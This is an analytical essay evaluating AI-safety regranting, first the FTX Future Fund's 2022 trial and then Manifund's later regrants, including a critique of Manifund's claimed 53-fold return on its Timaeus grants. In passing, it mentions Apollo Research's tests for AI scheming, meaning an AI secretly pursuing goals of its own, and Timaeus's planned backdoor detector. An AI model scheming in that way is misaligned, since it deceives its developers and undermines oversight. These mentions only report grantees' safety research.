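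The programs also funded different fields. AI received about 35 percent of the regranted money but only 7 percent of the staff-led money, while biosecurity received 44 percent of the open call's money and about 3 percent of the regranted money. Only one staff-led grant was in AI, so the fund's experience provides little evidence about whether regrantors choose better AI safety grants than staff do.

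The three routes also overlapped. Manifold Markets, the prediction-market company whose co-founder Austin Chen later started Manifund, received $1 million through regranting, and Beckstead and colleagues also listed it among the interesting proposals from the open call. The largest staff-led grant, $15 million, went to Longview Philanthropy to give to others, which the fund called another experiment with regranting. According to Fortune (2022), Longview's website listed Beckstead, the Future Fund's chief executive, and William MacAskill, a Future Fund adviser, as advisers to Longview. Staff-led grants could therefore also go to people the grantmakers knew well.

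### "About as good"

The Future Fund was more excited about regranting than about its other programs. It would not by default have known about most of the projects that regrantors funded, and it thought these projects seemed "about as good" as those it funded in other ways. This doesn't support the claim that regrantors pick better projects, but regranting could still have had more counterfactual impact. The fund had expected other donors to pay for most of its best staff-led grants if it didn't, and its experience had generally borne this out. If other donors would have funded a smaller share of the regrants, then regranting did more good with projects of the same quality.

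It is uncertain whether regrantors were better than central funders at finding newcomers. The FTX Future Fund was new and had a small staff, so other grantmakers may have known many of the people its staff had never heard of. The fund also encouraged novelty by warning regrantors, when it announced the program, that it was less likely to approve money for organizations that effective altruist funders usually support. Staff-led grants had no such rule, and two of the largest went to established organizations in the movement. A foundation that told its own staff to avoid the usual recipients might also have found more newcomers.

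The people who had designed the program and approved the grants also judged their quality, about ten weeks after the April expansion, when most grantees had barely started. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that the founders of new projects looked impressive on their earlier work, but acknowledged that it was too early to say how the new work would go or whether the program was wasting much money.

The Future Fund reported that its staff would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. This should ease worries that regrantors will spend carelessly. But it also means that the regrantors' separate judgment changed at most about a fifth of the spending, and that their main contribution was to bring projects to the staff's attention. If so, paying scouts to suggest grants might have achieved much of the same result, unless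 scouts without budgets would have searched less. The recommenders' results would have helped to test this.

The share by value also doesn't show how many regrants the staff doubted. A fifth of $31 million is about $6 million, and all the regrants under $500,000 together came to only about $9 million. The staff could have had doubts about four out of every five regrants and still have agreed with 80 percent of the spending, as long as they liked the large ones. They could also have disliked only two large grants. The share by number of grants would be more informative about the typical regrant, a small grant to a little-known person, but the fund didn't give it.

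The pay scheme may also have raised the agreement, because a regrantor who earns more when the fund later supports the same project has a reason to choose projects the staff will like. That discourages favors to friends, but also the unusual choices that a donor might want regrantors for.

### What the time savings leave out

The fund's evidence on staff time is stronger. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, even including the time spent setting up the program. Because the average regrant was also less than half the size of the average open-call grant, staff spent less than a quarter as long on each one. Excluding the $5 million regrant to Ought would raise regranting's staff time per dollar by about a fifth, possibly to a little over half of the open call's, if that grant took no longer to process than other regrants.

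These figures count only the time of the fund's own team. Regrantors did the searching and questioning that staff would otherwise have done, and the fund paid them for it. The fund also estimated that its other activities produced over twice as much value per hour as the open call. Dominik Peters asked in a comment whether that estimate included regrantors' time, but nobody from the fund answered. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the open call presumably took much more time from applicants, which makes a fair comparison difficult. If each of the 1,700 applicants spent five hours on the form, they spent 8,500 hours, or more than 120 for each project funded. A hundred regrantors would have had to work 85 hours each to match that. An hour of a grantmaker's time may be worth more than an hour of an applicant's, but counting everyone's time could well make regranting look better.

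The open call was a weak competitor to regranting in other ways. The fund had hoped it would attract founders from outside effective altruism, such as technology entrepreneurs, and was disappointed that most of the good applications came from people already in the movement or working on the same problems. A commenter, Locke_USA, doubted that outsiders with full-time jobs could develop a fundable plan in three weeks. Another, Minh Nguyen, had been following both effective altruism and cryptocurrency but first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the deadline. Regrantors had months and could go looking for people. The call still led to some grants that the fund might not otherwise have considered, including $1.5 million for the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine to work on the theory of AI alignment.

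Staff also lost a lot of time debating borderline applications, and Beckstead and colleagues thought that a future call could reduce this by relying more on outside contractors or regrantors. A central funder could use outside help in this way without giving anyone a budget. The fund also measured regranting's time savings only against the open call. It described the return on time from staff-led grants as pretty good but gave no figure, so its data don't show that regranting saves time compared with having staff look for projects themselves.

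By mid-June, fewer than half the regrantors had made all 168 grants, and the rest had made none. A few had spent their whole budgets and received more. The inactivity fits Ozzie Gooen's later worry about unspent budgets at Manifund. But idle regrantors cost a donor little, and someone who has met no promising applicant is right to wait. The larger problem is that the result would be hard to repeat, because it came from an active minority whom the fund couldn't fully identify in advance.

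### The review that FTX's collapse prevented

The fund planned to run the trial until October and then review the grants' quality more systematically. It was also working on a standard way to estimate cost-effectiveness across its programs. The fund's team had resigned by the time FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. In a letter that Fortune quoted, the team wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its promised grants. No review of the regranting trial seems to have appeared since.

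Even the program's final size is unclear. *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), an article on the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, reports that regrantors had committed just over $50 million by September 1. Manifund later put the amount distributed at $100 million, which is much closer to what the fund had set aside. Regrantors had committed about $20 million in the eleven weeks between mid-June and September 1, roughly their earlier pace. At that rate, they would probably have finished the six months with a large part of the money unspent.

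The Future Fund also did not pay every grant it had committed to. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) summarized a Reuters report that some grantees never got money they had been counting on, while others were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers, returned all its FTX funds. Open Philanthropy made grants to some of those affected, including $753,162 for individuals who needed help with career transitions.

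This makes the later record hard to interpret. If a project closed in 2023, the regrantor may have chosen badly, or the money may never have come. If a project flourished, a central funder may have rescued it. The bankruptcy also exposed a risk that has little to do with how well people choose grants. The fund had spread its decisions over more than 100 people but depended mainly on one donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, so they all lost their budgets at once.

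Researchers have little information for following up on the grants. Several commenters on the June update defended keeping regrantors' names private, arguing that a public list could bring regrantors too many requests and make them easy to manipulate. Without the names, outsiders can't link good or bad grants to the people who chose them, or check whether the most active regrantors were also the best. The public lists of grants survive in the Internet Archive, but users in the forum thread *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants* (2022) disagreed about whether the lists were complete.

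### Four AI regrants, four years on

What happened after a few of the AI regrants is public. The four below are only a small share of the 60 AI regrants made by mid-June, but at their maximum amounts they account for just over half of the money. The fund chose all four as examples for its update, so they are probably better than the typical regrant.

The $5 million for Ought looks like a commercial success. In September 2023, Ought turned Elicit into a separate company, moved most of its staff there and kept a stake (Ought, 2023). Elicit raised $9 million and had more than 200,000 users a month. By February 2025, when it raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million, its monthly users had doubled.

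But the regrant's purpose was to reduce the risk from advanced AI by developing systems whose reasoning people can supervise step by step, and a popular tool for searching scientific papers may or may not serve that purpose. Many people in AI safety would also have known about Ought without a regrantor's help, since its board in 2023 included Paul Christiano and Owain Evans, both prominent alignment researchers.

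A second regrant, of up to $490,000, went to ML Safety Scholars, a summer course run by the Center for AI Safety. Thomas Woodside, who managed the course, reported that more than 450 people applied and just over 100 got in. Of these, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Staff suspected 19 students of plagiarism. If the program used the whole grant, it cost about $7,800 per graduate, including a stipend of up to $4,500.

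Of the graduates, 44 said the course had made them think AI safety was more important, and one said the opposite. Most said they wouldn't have taken part without the stipend, which is some evidence that the money made a difference. But the survey excluded everyone who had dropped out, and students had to complete it to get their final payment. Woodside wrote that the real test would be what the students went on to do, and planned to ask them the following spring.

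AI Impacts, a small research group, expected up to $250,000 to repeat a survey of machine learning researchers about the future of AI. Harlan Stewart and Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts reported that the money never arrived. The group surveyed 738 researchers anyway, paying participants about $30,000 in total, and ran a survey about four times as large in 2023. AI Impacts' other funders included Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

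The regrantor had picked a project that others valued, but the survey survived without the fund's money, which suggests that the grant was less necessary than it looked. The promise of money may still have helped to start the work, and Stewart and Grace credited the fund's former team with substantial encouragement. The report on the survey apparently thanked the fund for paying for it, in a line that the journalist Sebastian Mallaby quoted and the recommendation site Upcarta preserved. The fund never made that payment, so anyone tracing its results through acknowledgments would have counted the payment by mistake.

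Thomas Kwa's grant is closest to the kind that supporters of regranting have in mind. Kwa received $37,500 for research on AI safety. METR's *Thomas Kwa*, a staff page, lists earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and in MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. At METR, Kwa published forecasts of how soon AI will automate AI research. Kwa's online profile shows a move to OpenAI by September 2026. A donor who wants more people in technical AI safety would be pleased with that result for $37,500, but might not be if they think working at OpenAI speeds up dangerous technology. It is unclear how much the regrant contributed, because at least three organizations also invested in Kwa's career and nobody knows what Kwa would have done without the money.

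## What became of grantees: Manifund's successes and weaker cases

Manifund's regrants are easier to track than the Future Fund's, because Manifund publishes the regrantors' names and some grantees have reported their results. In its 2026 appeal to donors, Manifund argued that a few successes can prove the program's value, because giving depends on occasional big successes. It listed six grants, five of which are described below. The sixth, for a benchmark called WMDP, raises questions about conflicts of interest.

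| Grantee | Regrants | Regrantors | Other money at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000, August 2023 | Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch | None yet, two applications pending |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | Tristan Hume, Hubinger, Abramovitch | $2 million |
| ChinaTalk | About $37,000, 2023 and 2024 | Joel Becker, Hubinger | Subscriptions and a few ads |
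| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $2,500 and $25,000, July 2023 | Austin Chen, Abramovitch | None earlier for Neuronpedia |
| Robert Long | $7,200, October 2023 | Becker | $4,820 from other donors on Manifund |

### Two groups that other funders also wanted

Timaeus studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Its founders suspected that training passes through abrupt changes, like water freezing, and that researchers could use these changes to work out what a network has learned. They called this developmental interpretability. The regrants paid for six months of work to test whether the approach was worth pursuing.

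Hubinger put the most money into Timaeus. He had mentored one of its founders, Jesse Hoogland, in the MATS training program. *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review of past regrants by Jesse Richardson, a new Manifund employee, calls this the sweet spot for regranting because donors can see that Hubinger is an expert, but only he knows which of his former students deserve money. By October 2023, when Timaeus announced its launch, Hubinger was also one of its two advisers.

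But other funders already knew about the project. The founders wrote in their Manifund proposal that they had no other money yet but had sent similar requests to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and to Lightspeed, another grant program. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave them $455,000 that autumn. Richardson thought the founders would probably, though not certainly, have got their later funding without the regrants, but that the regrants let them start several months earlier and with more financial security.

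Hoogland agreed that his team could start work months sooner. He was also "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public support helped significantly to win over later funders. He is better placed to judge the first claim than the second, which depends on why the Survival and Flourishing Fund decided to fund the team.

The quality of the research is harder to assess. Richardson concluded that developmental interpretability had proved worth pursuing, pointing to numerous papers and to talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, but admitted to being poorly placed to judge the agenda's chances. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the post that introduced the agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* by Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), and called the agenda one of the most interesting in AI alignment. Her opinion is more useful here than a list of funders because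 it addresses the ideas themselves.

The follow-up grant had more mixed results. In 2024 Timaeus asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 to apply its methods to immediate safety problems, and got $80,680. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* covers the four projects it had proposed. One became a position paper and then a paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Another contributed to a study that Timaeus never published, though some of the study's ideas went into a paper funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Timaeus didn't build the planned detector for hidden backdoors or do the fourth project, on a way of breaking models' safeguards. It blamed the funding shortfall and the usual changes of direction in research. By then the AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were paying for most of its work.

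Apollo Research depended even less on regrantors to discover it. It launched in May 2023 with eight people, to test whether AI systems deceive their developers, and had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund before any regrants arrived. The regrantors added $335,000, about a seventh of the total. Apollo has since grown to around forty people, built early tests for scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing goals of its own), and examined models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Manifund concedes that this case is less exciting than the others because larger funders had already backed Apollo.

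In a note in the 2025 review, Austin Chen recalled a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo. Everyone thought both groups were obviously good, but it wasn't clear which regrantor should spend part of a budget on them. So the regrantors didn't need rare private knowledge to see that the groups were promising. Their problem was that they were waiting for one another, partly because they had separate budgets. The regrants may still have done a lot of good by arriving early, but that is an argument for funding quickly, which a central funder can also do.

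### Smaller sums for people without institutions

The ChinaTalk grant fits the argument for regranting better. ChinaTalk is Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast about China and technology. In 2023 Schneider and a colleague were running it part-time on $35,000 a year, and Schneider lived mainly on consulting. ChinaTalk's Manifund proposal, *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI*, asked for $150,000, including $85,000 for a full-time researcher on China and AI safety.

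Becker was a longtime listener but found the proposal unfocused. He wondered why nobody else was funding what he considered the best English-language media on China. He thought Schneider might know less than he seemed to, or funders might be nervous about the politics. Schneider was uncomfortable answering some of Becker's questions in public, so they spoke on a call. Becker then consulted two people he trusted, including a China expert who had once been mildly skeptical of Schneider's technical knowledge. Both liked the idea. Becker offered $10,000, said that ChinaTalk could use at least $50,000, and promised to make the case to other regrantors.

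On the call, Becker also learned that Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, was reportedly very enthusiastic about ChinaTalk but too busy to consider grants of this size. Schneider hadn't thought to mention this in his application. The foundation apparently already liked ChinaTalk but lacked staff time, and Becker contributed a few hours of checking for a grant too small to justify a foundation's attention.

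Manifund's 2026 appeal wrongly calls the regrant ChinaTalk's first outside funding, and includes Emergent Ventures among the funders ChinaTalk has attracted. Marginal Revolution's *The third cohort of Emergent Ventures recipients* (2019) already lists Schneider as a recipient for newsletter and podcast work on Chinese technology. The economist Tyler Cowen, who also backs individuals through Emergent Ventures, his grant program, had therefore noticed Schneider four years before Becker did. In 2023 Schneider wrote only that ChinaTalk had no outside funding at that point.

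By spring 2025 ChinaTalk had 51,000 subscribers, up from 26,000 before the first regrant. It had also published a translated interview with the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, well before DeepSeek startled Western markets that January. It now has five full-time staff and funding from Coefficient Giving and the nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures. The regrants added up to about a year of its old budget, which must have helped, but ChinaTalk was already growing quickly. Schneider put its audience growth at 140 percent in the year before the grant, faster than afterwards. The regrantors also covered only a quarter of the request, too little to fund the full-time researcher. When Becker added another $5,000, he wrote that he had become "more bearish" but still broadly stood by his reasoning.

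In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Schneider praised Manifund for paying promptly and recalled that other grantmakers had paid nine months after they said they would.

Neuronpedia's first funding was $2,500 for a game. It later dropped that idea and built a platform for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic now use the platform. Joseph Bloom had been working independently for six months when a $25,000 regrant paid for six more. In that time he released SAE Lens, a software library that helps researchers break a network's activity into parts they can understand, and worked with DeepMind on a related project. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

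Neuronpedia's proposal didn't include the platform it later became, so nobody could have picked it for that. If the choice showed skill, it was skill at judging people. Other funders might also have made the grant. The Long-Term Future Fund, which often supported independent researchers, later gave to Neuronpedia, as did the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two others. Manifund doesn't say whether Neuronpedia or Bloom had asked any of them for money in 2023. The grant was only $2,500, so it was a reasonable bet in any case.

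Robert Long, a philosopher who works on whether AI systems could be conscious, received a grant almost as small. Becker had heard him wonder whether it would be a nuisance to ask an AI company for a desk and access to its models. Becker found this preposterous and thought Long should be asking whether to start a research group. He couldn't make Long do that, so he paid him to spend less time on podcasts and job applications. Becker calculated the amount on the grant's page, *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*. Those activities took about 20 hours a week, or 100 hours over five weeks. He rounded this up to 120 hours and paid $60 an hour, for a total of $7,200.

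Becker said he didn't think Long needed the money "in some sense" and expected to change only part of what Long did. He also disclosed that he had found out about the opportunity because they had been housemates for a couple of months.

Long later called the grant "absolutely clutch". It helped him finish a paper with Ethan Perez on whether AI systems' reports about themselves could be evidence of their moral status, and other researchers built on that work. A year after the grant he founded Eleos AI, which has tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for signs of welfare and raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic and Longview Philanthropy. Eleos still had only three people in November 2025.

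Five weeks of pay can't explain all of that. Long already had a doctorate from New York University, a recent and widely noticed report on AI consciousness, and a collaborator at an AI company. Becker was less keen on a second paper, which Long was writing with the philosopher Jeff Sebo, because it involved no experiments. Yet that collaboration also led to one of Eleos's best-known publications, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024), which argues that AI companies should start preparing for the possibility that their systems have interests of their own. The grant most plausibly helped Long finish a paper sooner, as he said it did. Becker's nagging may have mattered more than his money, and he could have nagged Long without a budget.

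### The regrants that Manifund called weaker fits

Richardson's 2025 review, which described its verdicts as low-confidence "hot takes", also named three grants that were weaker fits for regranting. Chen added that they were poor examples of what regranting could do that other funders couldn't, but not necessarily bad grants. One was a $250,000 grant to AI Frontiers, a publication whose editor-in-chief was the regrantor himself. The others went to Epoch AI and SaferAI.

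Epoch studies trends in AI. In January 2025 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave it $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark, or standard test of what AI systems can do. The public proposal on Manifund, *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*, lists the kinds of costs but doesn't describe the test. Chen approved the grant because Epoch didn't want competitors to build the benchmark first, and he expected details once it was released. Aschenbrenner noted on Manifund that the pilot might not work and that Epoch had other funding, though not for this project.

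Richardson had several objections. Secrecy meant that other funders couldn't learn from the grant. The same money could have funded several smaller projects, and Richardson would have liked other regrantors to share the cost, as they had with Timaeus. Epoch's usual funders weren't paying for the pilot, which might mean that they or Epoch valued it less than Epoch's other work. And AI companies can train their models against a good benchmark, so the project might speed up the technology that worries Manifund's donors. Epoch acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance AI, and as an organization it takes no position on whether that is good.

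Epoch didn't depend on the grant. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists its large donations, including $13.2 million from Coefficient Giving before January 2025, another $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Two other donors gave a combined $1 million in the same month as the regrant. Whether the pilot worked is still unclear to outsiders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes two new benchmarks, MirrorCode and EBR-bench, but doesn't connect either to Aschenbrenner's money.

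SaferAI is a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Adam Gleave gave it $100,000 in February 2025, most of what remained of his budget. In his note on Manifund, he praised its reputation and connections with policymakers, but warned that it was growing fast under inexperienced leaders and taking on many kinds of projects at once. He hadn't searched widely for alternatives and didn't claim that SaferAI was the best use of the money, only that it was good enough to fund. Critics who say that regrantors evaluate too shallowly could cite this, though few grantmakers of any kind are as candid.

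Richardson shared the worry about growth. If SaferAI lacked experienced managers as well as money, more money would do less good there than at a project that lacked only money. SaferAI also had several other funders. Gleave replied that very few AI policy groups in the European Union had gained any traction, that he could think of no other in France, and that SaferAI couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy, the largest source of funding. His last point is strong, because regranting is supposed to reach projects that the main foundation can't or won't support.

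In its one-line report to Manifund on the grant, SaferAI mentioned general support and hiring two machine learning researchers. Hiring researchers was the first item in its plan. In a talk that August, *The EU Code of Practice*, founder Siméon Campos (2025) described helping the technology company G42 write its safety framework and publishing SaferAI's own risk management framework. So the organization was still producing work six months after the grant, though that doesn't settle whether its managers were overstretched.

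Chen noticed that each of the three grants was for $100,000 or more and went from one extremely busy regrantor to an established organization with plenty of money. He offered these as warning signs rather than rules, because most regrants come from one person, busy people are often busy because they are good at things, and a proven organization may use an extra dollar better than a new one. He also admitted that famous regrantors help Manifund raise money, and didn't want to give that too much weight.

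The successes fit Richardson's pattern better than one might expect. Apollo got $335,000 after other funders had given it $2 million, and the WMDP grant was $190,000 from one of the regrantors behind the weaker cases. SaferAI is an awkward example of an organization with easy access to money. ChinaTalk and Neuronpedia differ from Epoch mainly in whether anyone else was funding them. That is a good reason for Manifund to prefer ChinaTalk and Neuronpedia, but it concerns the regrants' counterfactual impact and is little evidence of whether the regrantor judged the work correctly. None of the three weaker fits had clearly failed when Richardson wrote, and two were only a few months old.

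The 2024 *Shallow review of AI safety*, a guide to who is working on what in the field, falls in between. Gavin Leech, who had co-written the popular 2023 edition, asked for $8,000 for a basic update or $17,000 for a fuller one. Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd quickly gave $9,000. Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after one of its staff saw the project in a Manifund post, and other donors also contributed. Richardson counted it among the three best regrants.

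The new edition came out in December 2024 and was about as comprehensive as the first, but got roughly half the upvotes on LessWrong. Leech didn't produce a planned report for policymakers, which Open Philanthropy had declined to fund, and put the leftover money toward the 2025 edition. Nanda thought less of the grant than Richardson did, so in this case the regrantor was harsher than the program. The review now also has a website, where Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time people work in Timaeus's field.

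By 2026, Manifund was giving prospective donors a simpler version, in which the project began with $8,000 from Nanda and Coefficient Giving funded "the rest". According to Richardson, though, Coefficient Giving gave $5,000, less than either the regrantors or the other donors.

### Fifty-three times the money

Manifund's boldest claim concerns Timaeus, which received regrants in 2023. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new research organization it was forming with staff from the UK's AI Security Institute. Resolution then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund (2026) asked what the 2023 regrants would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup in which its donors owned shares.

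Manifund credits Timaeus with $32 million, which is 20 percent of Resolution's grant. That is about 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised from all donors in 2023, so Manifund multiplies the regrantors' $143,000 by 53 to get $7.6 million. It notes that this is more than the $5.2 million its whole regranting program had cost so far. In effect, Manifund credits the regrantors with 24 percent of the $32 million because they supplied 24 percent of Timaeus's money in 2023.

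Manifund calls the 20 percent conservative, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. Resolution's published list has seven founders, four of them from Timaeus, which would justify 57 percent if founders counted equally. They may not, since the research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, who came from the AI Security Institute, and Coefficient Giving described its grant as support for a new organization led by Irving. If Coefficient Giving would have given Irving's team the same amount without Timaeus, the right share is close to zero.

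The calculation also leaves out dilution. When a startup issues new shares, its early investors own a smaller fraction of it. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself every year, but doesn't reduce the early donors' stake for the later sales. If Timaeus sells a fraction *f* in each of the three yearly rounds from 2024 to 2026, the early donors keep (1 − *f*)³ of their original stake. If *f* is 20 percent, a common figure for startups, they keep 51 percent.

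| Share of the $160M credited to Timaeus | Multiple without dilution | Value of the regrants | Multiple with dilution | Value of the regrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | $1.9M | 7 | $1.0M |
| 10% | 27 | $3.8M | 14 | $2.0M |
| 20% (Manifund's figure) | 53 | $7.6M | 27 | $3.9M |
| 57% (share of founders) | 152 | $21.8M | 78 | $11.2M |

The regrants cover the program's $5.2 million cost if Timaeus deserves at least 14 percent of the credit without dilution, or 27 percent with it. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the $160 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organization needs, so some of it may never arrive. If only the guaranteed $108 million is counted, the regrants are worth just under the program's cost by Manifund's own method.

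A startup's value can jump like this too, but here nearly all of the return came from one funder's decision, which took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus two grants totaling $3.5 million. If Manifund had done its calculation then, using those two grants instead of the $32 million, it would have got a multiple of about 6 and a value of about $840,000. The estimate rose by 2026, although the quality of the regrantors' 2023 choice had not changed.

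The same calculation applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $455,000 to the same group in the same year. Its multiple is also 53, so its stake would be worth about $24 million. That fund chooses grants by combining several evaluators' opinions, which is much closer to central funding than Manifund's program is. If a 53-fold return shows that regrantors have good judgment, it shows the same about this fund's evaluators.

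Counting the regrants as a separate round would put the regrantors ahead of the fund, but only because their round was smaller. Manifund could argue for separate rounds on the grounds that its money came first and that a single yearly round hides this. If each round sold the same fraction of Timaeus, the regrantors' multiple before dilution would be 223 and the fund's would be 70. But if the regrantors had given half as much for the same stake, their multiple would have doubled, although Timaeus would have had less to work with. The regrantors also did not need to find a project that the fund had missed, since the fund already had an application from Timaeus.

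A larger problem is that the $32 million is money for Resolution to spend, whereas a startup's shares have value because investors expect profits. Attracting a big grant does good only as far as the project is better than what the funder would otherwise have funded. Suppose that Resolution's work is 10 percent more valuable than Coefficient's next-best option, that Timaeus accounts for 20 percent of it, and that without the regrants there was a one-in-four chance that Timaeus would never have started. The regrants' expected contribution is then 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 × $160 million, or $800,000. That is between five and six times what they cost, a very good return for a grant, but it would cover only about 15 percent of the program's spending.

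This leaves out the value of starting sooner, which both Hoogland and Manifund consider the main benefit. Manifund cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research, so it regards three extra months of safety work as very valuable. They could be, but a group that starts three months early doesn't necessarily finish three months early. Resolution's launch depended on Irving's team, on Coefficient's willingness to make much larger grants, and on AI systems that had recently become useful for mathematical research. It isn't obvious that any of these would have come later if Timaeus had been slower.

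### How the successes were chosen

Manifund picked its successes in 2026, with three years of hindsight, while raising money for the program. It had the AI system Claude rank its past regrants by how well they had turned out, then used the top five and the eighth. Manifund discloses this and links to both the ranking and the full list of grants. But any funder that has made a few hundred grants could produce a similar list, even if its typical grant achieved nothing.

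The list is incomplete even for a single regrantor. It includes two of Becker's grants, for ChinaTalk and Long. His Manifund profile shows that around the same time he also gave $10,000 to the Australian policy group Good Ancestors, $7,050 to an emergency-response project called ALERT and $2,500 to Holly Elmore, who was organizing people to demand a moratorium on frontier AI. These grants may also have gone well, but Manifund's appeal doesn't discuss them, so a donor can't tell from it whether two of the five succeeded or all of them did.

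Six successes among the roughly 185 regrants Manifund made before April 2025 would be a success rate of about one in thirty. That might be excellent or ordinary for small bets on new people. Finding out would require comparing it with the rate for a central funder that made similar bets at the same time, with both sets of grants judged in the same way.

Manifund mostly judges success by whether larger funders later supported its grantees. This is easy to count and is some evidence of good work, since those funders presumably looked at it. But the measure relies on the judgment of funders whose oversights are part of the reason the program exists. It can also count a grant as a success when nobody can see the results. Epoch's published figures show that it raised about $10 million in 2025 and $26.7 million in 2026. By Manifund's method, Aschenbrenner's $200,000 would count as having grown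 2.7-fold, whether or not the confidential benchmark worked.

SaferAI has the opposite problem. It can't take money from Coefficient Giving, so however good its work is, it can't receive the kind of grant that made Timaeus look so successful. Yet Richardson's first description of a great regrant included opportunities that Open Philanthropy might miss. A regrantor who wanted a high score on the 2026 measure would do better to predict what Coefficient will want to fund in two years, and fund it first, than to look for those opportunities.

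A commenter on the 53-fold estimate wanted to build that incentive into the system by having large funders repay small funders that had backed the same project earlier, much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund can repay speculation grants. Small funders would then have a reason to support promising groups right away instead of saving their budgets for projects that nobody else will fund. This would have stopped funders from waiting for each other to back Timaeus and Apollo, but it wouldn't have helped a project like SaferAI, which the largest funder can't fund.

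## Do regrantors reach people other funders miss? The grant records

Looking at all the grants, rather than a few successes, helps show how often regrantors find people whom other funders have missed. Manifund's public ledger lists 331 regrants from 22 regrantors to 201 projects. The 2025 cycle, which ran until June 2026, accounts for 146 of those regrants, worth about $2 million. The ledger rounds most amounts to the nearest $1,000, so totals are approximate.

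### Many small grants, but little of the money

In the 2025 cycle, 82 of the 146 grants (56 percent) were for less than $10,000. Regrantors paid $600 for someone to present a poster in Tokyo and $502 for a researcher's trip from China to a conference on controlling AI systems. A large foundation probably wouldn't spend staff time on either. But the 82 grants came to only about $257,000, or 13 percent of the money, and some of them were small additions to projects that other regrantors also supported. Of the 88 projects, 46 received less than $10,000 in total, and together they got about 7 percent of the money. A few weren't about AI, such as a campaign against killing male chicks.

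Ryan Kidd, who runs the MATS training program, and Austin Chen made most of the small grants, with 27 each. Everyone else made 28 combined. Having a budget evidently isn't enough to make a regrantor want to write $2,000 checks. A central funder could presumably find someone who wants to, as Kidd and Chen do.

The five largest projects received $865,000, just under 44 percent of the total. The regrantors' choices also overlapped. More than half of the grants (78) went to 25 projects with more than one regrantor, and those projects received about 64 percent of the money. Chen often adds a little money to projects he is approving, which inflates the count. Without his grants, 16 projects still had at least two regrantors, and they received just over half the money.

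That is more agreement than one would expect if each regrantor relied on contacts the others lacked. The overlap doesn't prove that they all know the same people, because regrantors read one another's comments and sometimes share a cost on purpose. But some clearly do know the same people. Thomas Larsen and Lauren Mangla both work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and both gave to the same two of the ten largest projects.

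### Sorting the twenty largest projects

The 20 largest projects took about $1.54 million, or 77 percent of the money. In the table below, a project counts as "already backed" if there is evidence of an earlier grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund. It counts as "known but hard to fund" if it was already established and a regrantor described an obstacle that kept large funders from supporting it. It counts as "new" if its own funding history shows no donor before the regrantor.

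The evidence is the projects' own statements, Open Philanthropy's record of one grant, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2023) list for the second half of 2023. This covers only part of the three funders' records, and a complete search could well show that some of the unresolved projects already had backing.

| Group | Projects | Regrants | Share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Sean Peters and his group, Lyptus Research (three entries) | $223,000 | 15% |
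| Already backed | Lightcone Infrastructure, AI Digest, PIBBSS | $257,000 | 17% |
| Known but hard to fund | Forethought, Apart Research, research on acausal cooperation | $560,000 | 36% |
| Unresolved | 11 others | $495,000 | 32% |

Even if all 11 unresolved projects were new, new grantees would have received 47 percent of this money. The true figure is probably lower, because the 11 include organizations that a foundation interested in AI could easily find, such as the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

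Some of the placements are debatable. Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, counts as already backed because the Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded it $410,000 in its 2023 round. But Larsen and Mangla both wrote that Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual funders, so it could as easily go in the third group. Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, is in the third group because Gavin Leech, one of its regrantors, listed it among several training groups that struggle to get institutional funding. But it was two and a half years old and had 22 peer-reviewed publications when it asked for $954,800.

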